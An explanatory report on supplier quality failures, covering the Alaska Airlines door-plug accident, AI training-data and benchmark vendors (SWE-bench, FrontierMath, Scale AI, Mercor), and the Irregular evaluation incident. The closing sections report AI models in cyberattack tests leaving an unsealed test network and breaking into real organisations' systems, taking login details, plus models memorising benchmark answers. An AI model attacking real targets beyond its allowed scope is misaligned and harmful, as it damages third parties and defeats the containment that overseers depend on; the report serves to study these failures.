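Twelve stops, six on each side, keep the plug from moving outwards. At each stop, a pin on the plug presses against a pad on the fuselage frame. To open the plug, a mechanic slides it up until the pins clear the pads and then tips the top out. Four bolts prevent this upward movement, so the mechanic has to remove them first. On the Alaska airplane, the plug moved up by fractions of an inch over about 150 flights until the pins slipped off the pads.

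The investigators never found the bolts, but they are confident the bolts were missing before the plug moved. A plug forced upwards past its bolts would have damaged the metal around the holes, and they found no such damage. Faint washer marks showed that the upper holes had once held bolts. A pilot walking around the airplane before a flight would probably not have noticed anything, because the gap at the edge of the plug was at most about half an inch larger than normal. According to Good Morning America, the NTSB said even one properly installed bolt could have kept the plug on.

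### Five rivets

Spirit AeroSystems built the fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, and its staff recorded installing all four bolts on 28 July 2023. The fuselage reached Renton on 31 August. The next day Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets in the frame just ahead of the left plug. Quik Tek, one of Spirit's suppliers, had installed them, so Spirit was responsible for the repair.

Spirit kept a team of 4 managers, 20 mechanics and 2 quality staff at Renton for this kind of work. All were contractors hired locally. They had to follow Boeing's quality system and could not take apart anything already finished. If a finished part was in their way, Boeing's employees had to remove it, and a Boeing inspector had to approve the repair afterwards.

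| September 2023 | Events at Renton |
|---|---|
| 1st | Boeing's staff find the rivets and write a repair order |
| 6th | A Spirit contractor records that he has replaced the rivets; Boeing's quality staff find them "just painted over" |
| 8th | Spirit declares the damage acceptable |
| 11th | Boeing disagrees and insists on new rivets |
| 14th to 17th | Boeing's staff refer the delay to second-level managers, then to a director |
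| 18th | Someone opens the plug by 11 a.m., and Spirit's mechanics get access |
| 19th | Someone closes the plug, without its bolts, between 5:09 and 6:39 p.m. |
| 20th | A Boeing inspector gives final approval to the paperwork |

Spirit later explained that the contractor had confused the airplane with another one he was working on that day. A Spirit quality inspector had also signed for the work. Boeing caught the false record and then rejected an inadequate repair, so its check on its supplier worked. But Boeing did not check its own work on the plug, which mattered far more to the airplane's safety than the rivets did.

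### Who opened and closed it

The investigators could not find out who opened the plug. Boeing allowed only its door team, 24 people under one manager, to open or close a plug. At 7 a.m. on 18 September, an internal message recorded that the door manager had said a mechanic was opening the door. Badge records show that the manager, a team leader and three team members were at the fuselage that morning.

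The manager later stated that he did not remember asking anyone to open the plug. The team leader recalled that the manager had first asked him to open a door, which would only have meant turning a handle, and had then realised that it was probably a plug. The team leader said he had replied that a plug needed special tools. He told the investigators that he did not have those tools and was sure that nobody in his crew had opened the plug.

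It is just as unclear who closed the plug. Someone closed it during the second shift, when no one from the door team was on duty. In June 2024 a Boeing executive told journalists that "we know the move crew closed the plug", meaning the workers who prepare airplanes to leave the factory. At the NTSB's hearing two months later, she agreed that the interviews did not show this. A technician had strapped the plug up on the 18th so he could move a stand out of the way, but it was still open the following afternoon. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, so the footage from those days was gone by the time of the accident.

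None of the 17 production workers the NTSB interviewed said they knew who had done either job or why there was no record. The investigators therefore could not tell whether the person who opened the plug was unaware of the rule or ignored it. Some witnesses may have had reasons to say little. The team leader felt at risk of reprisal while Boeing was looking for the people involved.

### A missing record and a missing inspection

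Boeing's procedure required a removal record whenever someone disturbed finished work. The record canceled the earlier approval of the part. It also listed the steps for reinstalling the part and who had to sign for them, ending with a quality inspector. Without a record, the plug still counted as installed and approved, and nobody had a reason to send an inspector.

The inspector who gave the final approval on 20 September confirmed that every step in the rivet repair had a signature, but she did not look at the airplane. By then the wall panels covered the plug, so looking would probably not have helped. She told the investigators that the right time to catch the problem was when Boeing wrote the repair order. An inspector should have asked then whether the repair required a removal, and checked that the removal record was attached.

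Boeing kept its information about the repair in two systems. The production records contained the repair order and should also have contained the removal record. Staff used a separate message tracker to ask other departments for help. On 17 September someone wrote in the tracker, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." This was correct, but the message was not a work instruction, so it neither created a removal record nor prevented anyone from opening the plug without one.

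Spirit's staff had no access to the tracker. They knew they were waiting to reach the rivets and, by 11 a.m. on the 18th, that they could. Their repair order covered the rivets, so their job was finished once they had replaced them. Restoring the plug was Boeing's job, but because there was no record of its removal, the task was not on anyone's work list.

Having two firms on the same factory floor made the mistake more likely in two ways. First, it split one job into three: opening the plug, replacing the rivets and closing the plug. A single crew that removed four bolts to reach some rivets would probably remember to put them back. Second, the disagreement over the rivets delayed the repair. When Boeing found the problem with the rivets, the airplane was at the start of the production line, where Boeing's most experienced door mechanic normally worked. By the time someone opened the plug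 17 days later, the airplane was at the last of the line's ten positions, other crews were trying to finish it, and the mechanic was on leave.

But the split between firms does not fully explain the accident. The plug was open for more than a day, and the people who closed it seem to have been different from those who opened it, though probably all were Boeing employees. The same thing could have happened if Boeing's own mechanics had replaced the rivets.

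There were two other chances to notice the missing bolts. Boeing's staff could not finish the inspection plan that had identified the rivets, so they used a "short stamp", which marks part of a job as done. They stamped every step except the last, but they should have marked the steps that needed repeating around the plug after the repair. The repeat inspection would have included a check for open holes, and the NTSB thought it might have revealed the missing bolts.

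The other chance to notice the missing bolts came on the evening of the 19th, when Boeing employees were texting each other about putting the cabin interior back and one sent a photograph of the closed plug. The photograph shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. The employees were not discussing the bolts, and they may never have seen what a properly closed plug looks like.

### A rare job with a 50-page instruction

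The fuselages arrived from Wichita with their plugs already closed, so the door team had no routine reason to open one. Boeing's records show that workers opened or removed plugs on only six airplanes at Renton between the start of 2022 and September 2023. The factory was building at least 30 airplanes a month, so this was at most about 1% of them.

One member of the door team, with about 25 years' experience of 737 doors, usually did the job. He believed only he could work on every type of door, and he had taught himself to open plugs from a technical document. He had shown one or perhaps two colleagues how to do it. The NTSB interviewed four other team members. Each had worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none had ever opened a plug. They had learned mainly by following a colleague around for a few months. Boeing had no list of tasks they needed to learn and kept no record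 of what they had learned, so a manager could not look up who could open a plug.

The workforce as a whole had also become less experienced. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and then the pandemic, Boeing cut production and lost many older workers. It began hiring quickly again in 2022, and many of the new employees had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme said a decade earlier about half of employees had more than ten years' experience, but by the time of the investigation only 25 or 30% did. Boeing did not formally assess the risks of this change.

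An inexperienced worker can still do a rare job correctly with clear instructions. Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long, linked to other instructions, and listed more exceptions to the rule than cases where the rule applied. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years. According to one executive, the company added text each time it found people not following the instruction, which made it steadily harder to use.

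Boeing had plenty of evidence that this was not working. Its audits repeatedly found unauthorized removals on several production lines, and employees sent in 35 reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024. Between 2018 and 2023 the instruction also came up in 16 compliance cases with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), nine disclosed by Boeing and seven raised by the FAA. The problems Boeing disclosed included a wing panel that had come off in flight. In June 2023 Boeing began a formal review of the risks, and in July, about eight weeks before someone opened the plug, it reminded all employees of the rules on removals. It had not finished the review when the accident happened.

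### The probable cause and the FAA

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the separation of the plug due to Boeing's "failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight" needed to ensure that factory staff could "consistently and correctly comply with its parts removal process". That process was meant to document the removal of the bolts and make sure that someone put them back.

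The NTSB named one contributing cause, the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance and audit planning activities". The FAA had not adequately identified the "repetitive and systemic nonconformance issues" in the removal process or ensured that Boeing dealt with them. The statement of probable cause does not mention Spirit. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA" (NTSB, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025).

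In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations. None referred to the instruction on removals, although FAA inspectors had worked with Boeing on the compliance cases about it and knew its history. The FAA planned each year's audits with a tool that rated the risk at each factory, but the inspectors the NTSB interviewed did not know how it determined what they should look at. Renton's size alone would have given it the highest risk rating. The FAA normally destroyed its compliance records after five years, which made it harder to see that a problem had lasted ten years.

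The FAA supervises Spirit mainly through Boeing. Boeing holds the production certificate and has to control its suppliers, so the FAA audits a supplier to check how well Boeing is controlling it. In the same year it made 16 such audits at Spirit's plants, 12 of them in Wichita, and inspected products there 32 times. The audits led to 27 alleged violations, and Boeing drew up the plans to correct them. This arrangement is reasonable for finding bad rivets, but no audit in Wichita could have found the fault with the plug, because the plug was in good order when it left.

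Only five FAA inspectors were assigned to the 737 programme at the time. Todd Inman, an NTSB board member, criticised the FAA for having too few inspectors to cover every shift at Boeing's factory. More inspectors would help, but an inspector on the second shift would still have needed luck to pass this plug in the hours before the wall panel covered it. An FAA audit of how Boeing's staff created removal records would have been more likely to lead to a remedy.

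After the accident, the FAA halted the expansion of 737 MAX production, sent more inspectors to Renton and Wichita, and set out to hire more than 15 others. It also audited the 737 line again and found problems with process control, product control, and the handling and storage of parts. In October 2024, the Department of Transportation's inspector general identified similar weaknesses in how the FAA planned audits and in how it spotted repeated problems. The FAA gave itself until March 2028 to finish its response.

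### The 787 and its suppliers

Boeing had been handing more of its work to other firms for about two decades. Spirit was formed in 2005, when Boeing sold part of the business that made its aircraft structures. For the 787, Boeing went further and had suppliers design large components and whole systems. Some suppliers also built major sections of the airplane and installed the equipment inside them before Boeing joined the sections.

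The FAA's *Boeing 787–8 Design, Certification, and Manufacturing Systems Review* (2014), by a team of FAA and Boeing specialists, found that Boeing's requirements did not always reach the bottom of the supply chain complete and accurate. In some cases, neither Boeing nor its main suppliers had made clear which smaller firm was responsible for a particular requirement. When a requirement was ambiguous, some suppliers decided they had met it without asking for clarification.

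In one example, some positions on the wing needed a fuel tank access door that could withstand an impact, and the original design made it physically impossible to fit the weaker type there. A later improvement to the door removed this feature by mistake, so the two types became interchangeable.

Boeing also let suppliers carry out some of its inspections. The reviewers thought this worked well overall, but not every supplier followed the industry's standards for training and testing inspectors. They noted that no other US aircraft manufacturer had shared so much responsibility with its suppliers, and that the FAA's policies did not fit this arrangement. Boeing responded to its early difficulties by stationing many of its employees at some suppliers' plants.

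The team concluded that the 787 was safe and that Boeing's use of suppliers had not directly caused the faults the team examined. It attributed them mostly to poor communication and coordination, which can affect any large new airplane. The team was not independent, because about half its members were Boeing employees. Separating the use of suppliers from poor communication is also a little generous to Boeing, because dividing a design among more firms creates more communication to get wrong. Still, the reviewers had looked closely at particular faults and found that many were ordinary defects of a new model.

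### Buying Spirit back

Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit in December 2025 (Boeing, 2026). Spirit also supplied Airbus, and the FTC, the US competition regulator, alleged that Boeing could use the purchase to raise Airbus's costs or restrict its supplies. The FTC's order requires Boeing to sell significant parts of Spirit and to keep supplying rival makers of military aircraft.

Most of the results so far come from Boeing. Ihssane Mounir, who runs its supply chain, told a conference that defects from Spirit had fallen by about 60% and that Boeing was spending about 40% less time on suppliers' problems than in 2024, according to Ryan's *Boeing Reports Supply Chain Quality Improvements*. These figures are encouraging, but they are not good evidence that the purchase improved quality. Mounir measured the fall in defects from the introduction of extra inspections, and Boeing had begun checking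 and approving fuselages at the Wichita plant, before they were shipped, well before it owned the plant. Boeing also now expects the customer contracts it inherited from Spirit to cost $455 million more than it had thought, an increase of 43%, according to *Boeing rechnet mit deutlich höheren Kosten für Spirit-Übernahme* on the German trade site airliners.de.

There is a good case for owning Spirit. Nobody would have needed to open the plug if the rivets had been sound, and Spirit had missed defects in other fuselages it sent to Boeing. Each repair at Renton can introduce a new mistake, so better fuselages should mean fewer mistakes. An owner can also settle a dispute over five rivets faster than a customer can, and it can give everyone the same records. But buying Spirit does not bring Spirit's own suppliers in-house, and one of those suppliers had installed the rivets.

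Boeing's purchase of Spirit does much less to address the missing inspection, which was Boeing's job. Spirit had installed the bolts correctly, and its mechanics were not allowed to open the plug. Boeing was responsible for the instruction on removals, the door team's training and the records system. Its audits had found missing or faulty removal records on its other production lines too. If Boeing had owned Spirit in 2023, the same employees would have opened the plug with the same training. Michael Graham, another NTSB board member, doubted that Boeing's systems would have prevented a similar accident even if workers had documented this removal and replaced the bolts.

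Boeing could make the changes most likely to prevent a repeat without buying another company. It revised the instruction in June 2024, and only people who have taken extra training can now start a removal record. New members of the door team have to watch each task, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. Boeing must also assess the risk and plan how to manage it before moving an airplane with important work unfinished to the next position on the line. These measures are sensible, but most still depend on the person who opens a plug recognizing that the work needs a record.

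Boeing and Spirit have also designed a plug that makes missing bolts easier to notice. Removed bolts will hang from short cords, so that a colleague can see they are not in place. Two additional catches will stop the plug from moving upwards even without the bolts, and workers will not be able to fit the wall panel until the catches are engaged. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start installing the new design in 2026, once the FAA had certified it. The design should work even if nobody records the repair, provided that no later redesign removes its safeguards, as one did with the 787's fuel tank doors.

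## Data labels, training data and test sets bought by AI developers

Boeing's staff could reject Spirit's rivet repair because they had a standard to compare it with. AI developers buy labels, training data, training tasks and test sets from data vendors, and use them to build and measure their models. Much of what they buy, however, is human judgement, and often the only way to check one person's judgement is to ask another person.

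| What the developer buys | What the vendor's worker does | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Sorts items into categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe" | Teach the model the wrong category |
| Preference ratings | Compares two answers from a model and picks the better one | Teach the model to please raters with bad answers |
| Expert-written tasks | Writes a hard question in law or medicine, say, with a correct answer | Teach the model the expert's mistake |
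| Training environments | Builds a simulated workplace where the model can practise, and a program that scores it | Reward the model for satisfying a faulty scoring program |
| Test sets | Writes problems and an answer key to measure the finished model | Give the developer a false idea of what the model can do |

An error in a test set probably matters more than one in training data. A training set may contain many thousands of items, so a few bad ones have little effect unless they all share a mistake. A test set may have only a few hundred problems, and one wrong answer in the key can change the score of every model tested on it.

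Several firms can stand between the developer and the person who does the work. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore), drawing on a report by Inc. magazine, describes how Google bought training data from the vendor Scale AI, whose platforms Remotasks and Outlier were used by independent contractors to do the work. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor, a competitor of Scale AI, recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature to produce data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Recruiters can add another firm between developer and worker. *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, beSpacific's extract from an article in The Verge and New York Magazine, begins with a job seeker answering a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles,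 which promised copywriting work from $45 an hour.

The developer's instructions have to pass down the same chain, just as the resistance limits for the Kansas City cables had to reach the firm that tested them. A contractor who carefully follows an outdated guideline will produce consistent but incorrect labels.

### How vendors check labels

To find careless workers, a vendor can hide items with known answers among the real ones. Suppose it hides 20 and requires 18 correct answers. A careless worker who gets 70% of items right would pass about 4% of the time, but the vendor would also reject about 8% of careful workers who get 95% right. This check works best for questions with short, fixed answers and is much harder to use for essays or legal advice, where two good answers can look quite different. The vendor's answers can also be wrong, in which case the check penalises workers who got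 the item right.

The vendor can also give each item to several people and use the majority answer. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

If three labelers are each right 90% of the time and all make the same mistakes, perhaps because the guidelines mislead them, their majority vote is also right only 90% of the time. The vendor gains no accuracy by paying three people instead of one.

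When labellers disagree, the vendor can ask an expert to decide, a step called adjudication. Reviewing only the disputed items saves the expert's time, but if all the labellers make the same mistake on an item, the expert never sees it.

### What Cohen's kappa measures

Vendors and researchers often report how far two labellers agree. The plain percentage can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people label the same 100 chatbot answers:

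| | Second labeller: safe | Second labeller: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: safe | 80 | 5 |
| First labeller: unsafe | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 answers. But each of them marks 85% of the answers "safe", so they would agree 74.5% of the time even if they assigned the labels at random in those proportions. Both would choose "safe" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time and "unsafe" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time.

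Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means that the labellers always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would predict. The kappa here is much less impressive than the 90% agreement rate. Between them, the two labellers in the table marked 20 answers unsafe, but they agreed on only 10 of those. A labeller who marked every answer safe without reading it would agree with either of them 85% of the time, and the kappa would be 0.

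But a high kappa does not prove that the labels are correct. Suppose eight of the 80 answers that both labellers called safe explain, in technical language, how to make something dangerous, and neither labeller knows enough chemistry to notice. The kappa is still 0.61. If they had agreed on all 100 answers, the kappa would be 1, and those eight labels would still be wrong. Repeated tests of the Hubble mirror similarly agreed because they all used the same faulty instrument.

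### SWE-bench Verified

Outsiders can check some of the coding test sets because the problems are public. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and similar requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. It passes if the new code satisfies two sets of tests that the model cannot see. One set should fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that the repair has not broken anything else.

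The programmers who repaired the code wrote many of these tests to check their own repairs, so the tests can reject a different repair that works just as well. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems. It had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers independently checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then commonly reported their scores on it when they released new models.

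OpenAI later reviewed the set again and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It picked the 138 problems that one of its own models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, rather than a random sample. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

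In 49 of these problems, the tests required details of one particular repair. One test, for example, looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. A model that fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One of these repairs fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. The remaining seven had other flaws.

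The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the 500. The other 362 could include more flawed problems, including some with tests so lenient that they accept a wrong repair. An audit that starts from a model's failures is unlikely to find such lenient tests.

Three experts had reviewed each of these problems in 2024 but missed many flaws, perhaps because they compared the tests with the original repair, which was bound to pass. Reviewers can easily overlook a test that requires a certain function name until somebody writes a correct repair with a different one.

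The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact wording from the description, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the description omitted.

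This helps explain why the scores had become hard to interpret. A model that used only the descriptions would have found it difficult to score much above 84% because of the 82 flawed problems. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would have depended increasingly on remembering the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro.

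### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI made SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and covers more programming languages. OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases. Other organisations also relied on it. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, announced that it would use the benchmark to track models on its public dashboard.

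Later in 2026, OpenAI audited the tasks themselves and retracted its recommendation, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
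- Five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number could be higher.

Some of the faults lower scores because overly strict tests reject good repairs, while others raise scores because the tests check too little and accept incomplete ones. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common judgement was that the tests checked too little, but the agents put only 4.1% in that group. In eight months, the leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the agents' count, which included fewer faulty tasks, only 531 were sound. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks,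 because the tests were lenient, it remembered the solution, or it guessed what the tests required.

OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, because its own models take these tests and their failures look less serious if it shows that a test is broken. This objection applies particularly to the first audit, which started from problems that OpenAI's model had failed. However, OpenAI also published evidence that its models had memorised answers, and the second audit counted faults that make scores too high.

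Others have criticised SWE-bench Pro too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it does not seem to include tests that are too lenient. The writer says the set's maintainers did not reply when told of the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. OpenAI's main conclusion therefore seems sound, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

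OpenAI should probably have audited SWE-bench Pro's tasks before recommending them. It had just learned that three expert reviews per problem were not enough, and these tasks also came from the history of real software projects. A manufacturer that rejected one supplier's parts for a hidden defect would normally check the next supplier's parts for it before using them.

### FrontierMath

Having experts write new problems avoids the difficulties of reusing old software tests, but experts also make mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research institute. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but had people check them before it changed the set.

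The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Corrected | Removed | Left in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 135 | 12 | 338 |

In all, Epoch corrected or removed 147 (42%) of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. The old answer key had therefore probably marked some of the models' correct answers wrong.

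A problem that takes a specialist several days to solve also takes a long time to check, and few people can check it. Capable AI models can now do some of this checking cheaply, which is why OpenAI used them on SWE-bench Pro. But a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author or the models it is helping to grade, so people still need to review the errors it reports and a sample of the problems it passes.

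Epoch AI has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems. Keeping the rest private makes it less likely that a model was trained on the answers, but it also prevents most outsiders from looking for errors. SWE-bench was public, so anyone could find its errors, but models could also learn its answers. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI, whose models are tested on FrontierMath, can therefore see problems that its competitors cannot.

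### Answers written by chatbots

Developers keep most of their training data secret, so much of what outsiders know about its quality comes from leaks and interviews. Inc. magazine obtained internal Scale AI documents about Bulba Experts, a project for Google that was supposed to use specialists in the relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents called spam. According to Landymore, this included gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

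A former manager who had approved contributors' work told Inc. that nobody verified the contributors' degrees, even when the client required them. The manager also recalled receiving 800 spammers at once from the team that assigned workers. Some people Scale had removed got back in by hiding their location. Guidelines advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT. Such programs can miss machine-written text and wrongly flag text that people wrote themselves.

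Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents suggest that Scale had a serious problem with its contributors, but they do not show how much of the bad work reached Google.

The usual checks are less effective when workers use chatbots. A chatbot may answer the hidden test items correctly. Workers who ask the same chatbot the same question also tend to get similar answers, so their agreement can rise while the developer gets less of the human expertise it paid for. The developer may even train its model on a competitor's output. To check the work, the developer can have its own specialists redo a random sample, like the aluminium buyer who retests delivered metal, but they will need time and may reasonably disagree with a good answer.

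### Pay, time limits and secrecy

The way vendors pay workers can encourage shortcuts. Suppose a vendor pays $3 for an answer that takes ten minutes to write carefully. A careful worker earns $18 an hour, while one who pastes in a chatbot's answer every two minutes earns $90 until caught. Paying by the hour removes most of this incentive, but the vendor may then set a time limit for each task, and a worker who runs out of time has to guess or hand in something unfinished.

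Irregular work may also make people less careful. Almost Social's blog post *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes the same article in The Verge and New York Magazine. Workers learned at seven in the evening that new tasks were coming. One asked how long the tasks would last, and another wanted to know "whether I can sleep or not". Nobody told them, so they exchanged tips on staying awake. The passage does not measure the quality of their work, but tired people probably make more mistakes.

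Business Insider reported that Mercor had ended Musen, a large project for Meta with more than 5,000 workers at its peak. Several contractors said they had expected it to last until the end of the year. Mercor offered them similar work on another project at $16 an hour, $5 less than before, according to Briefly's summary, *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Mercor called the information inaccurate but would not say which details it disputed, and stressed that the work was temporary. Contractors for Scale have also complained of pay cuts and long unpaid introductions to new projects, according to another Briefly summary of Business Insider's reporting, *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. Unpaid training seems particularly short-sighted, because workers should be learning the guidelines at that stage and have a reason to rush if nobody pays them for it.

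Secrecy makes it harder for workers to report problems. Workers who know a project only by a code name, such as Musen, cannot warn the client that the guidelines make no sense or that colleagues are using chatbots. They can only tell the vendor, which decides who gets the next task. Developers have good reasons to keep their projects secret, but they could let workers report problems to an outside firm that passes on complaints without naming the client.

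### The Mercor breach and Meta's stake in Scale

A vendor can put its clients at risk even if its data is accurate. In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack through three suppliers:

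1. A hacking group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to obtain the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM.
2. With those details, the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 27 March. They remained available for about 40 minutes.
3. The malicious code was designed to collect passwords and access keys from the computers that ran it. Mercor was among the companies affected.

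Mercor's clients could have checked its security thoroughly without thinking to ask about a scanner two suppliers further up the supply chain. They could have limited the damage more easily by controlling what data Mercor kept, for example by requiring it to delete files at the end of each project.

It is not clear what the attackers took. Lapsus$, an extortion group, later claimed to have Mercor's data, but Nolan reported that Mercor did not answer specific questions about the claim. Reports that the breach had exposed clients' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the breach and that outside specialists were investigating.

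Meta told the Wall Street Journal that it had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI also investigated but did not pause its projects, The Next Web reported. A developer that depends on one vendor for specialist data may not be able to stop work quickly, and stopping after a breach will not recover files it has already shared.

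By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. The plaintiffs alleged that the breach had exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. They also alleged that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Monitoring might help a vendor catch workers who copy from chatbots, but it also leaves the vendor with a large store of private information to protect.

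Because Mercor works for several competing developers, one breach could expose information from all of them. A competitor might also learn a developer's methods by buying a stake in the developer's vendor. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Within days, OpenAI confirmed it was phasing out its work with Scale. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) notes that OpenAI had already begun this and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data. Google also stopped working with Scale, according to Landymore. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, argues that neutrality has become part of what a data vendor sells.

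Meta's pause followed a security breach, and Google left Scale after a competitor invested in it. Neither is reported to have acted because of bad labels, though they may well have complained about quality in private. Companies often find out about a breach when hackers publish or try to sell the stolen files, but nobody may ever notice a wrong label in a training set.

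## Irregular: one misconfigured test environment at four AI developers

AI developers also buy safety tests from outside firms, and a fault in those tests can harm other organisations as well as produce a wrong score. In 2026 a small company called Irregular was testing how well unreleased AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were meant to attack fictional companies inside a sealed network, but the network had an open connection to the internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations, and some of them took login details and reached private data.

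Irregular is an evaluation vendor, an outside firm that tests a model's capabilities or safety for its developer. Buyers who trusted Sapa's laboratory risked getting bad metal with a false certificate. A developer that gives an evaluation vendor a capable model with its safeguards switched off also has to make sure the vendor can contain it.

### A sealed network that was open

Irregular started in 2023 as Pattern Labs and has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In its capture-the-flag exercises, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find hidden information. Anthropic's models took these tests without the safeguards the company adds before release, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*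 (2026). Those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

Without them, containment depended on the test environment, meaning the computers, network and fictional scenario the vendor sets up for the model. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of that environment.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a medium-sized company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company, and their initial review missed a little-known website that already used it. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the simulated target's internal addresses. In the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it attacked the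 real website. At Anthropic, this happened in four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, after the model had trouble reaching the simulated target.

Because the connection was open, the shared name gave the model a real target that seemed to fit its instructions. The name would have been harmless in a sealed network.

The published accounts do not make clear why the connection was open. Anthropic blamed both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" that neither firm knew about. A misunderstanding could mean that Irregular's staff intended the connection to be on without Anthropic realising, while a misconfiguration would mean that nobody intended it. Irregular called the access unintentional, but also argued that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

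Either way, Anthropic had told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, and nobody checked that the network matched the prompt. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in a similar way, because nobody checked that Lockheed Martin's file used the units JPL expected.

### Six months unnoticed, seven weeks of announcements

Anthropic found the problem only because OpenAI had reported a different one. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into the AI company Hugging Face (discussed in a later section). Anthropic then searched its own records for anything similar.

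| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems during one of Irregular's tests |
| From April | Three more incidents involve Anthropic's models |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
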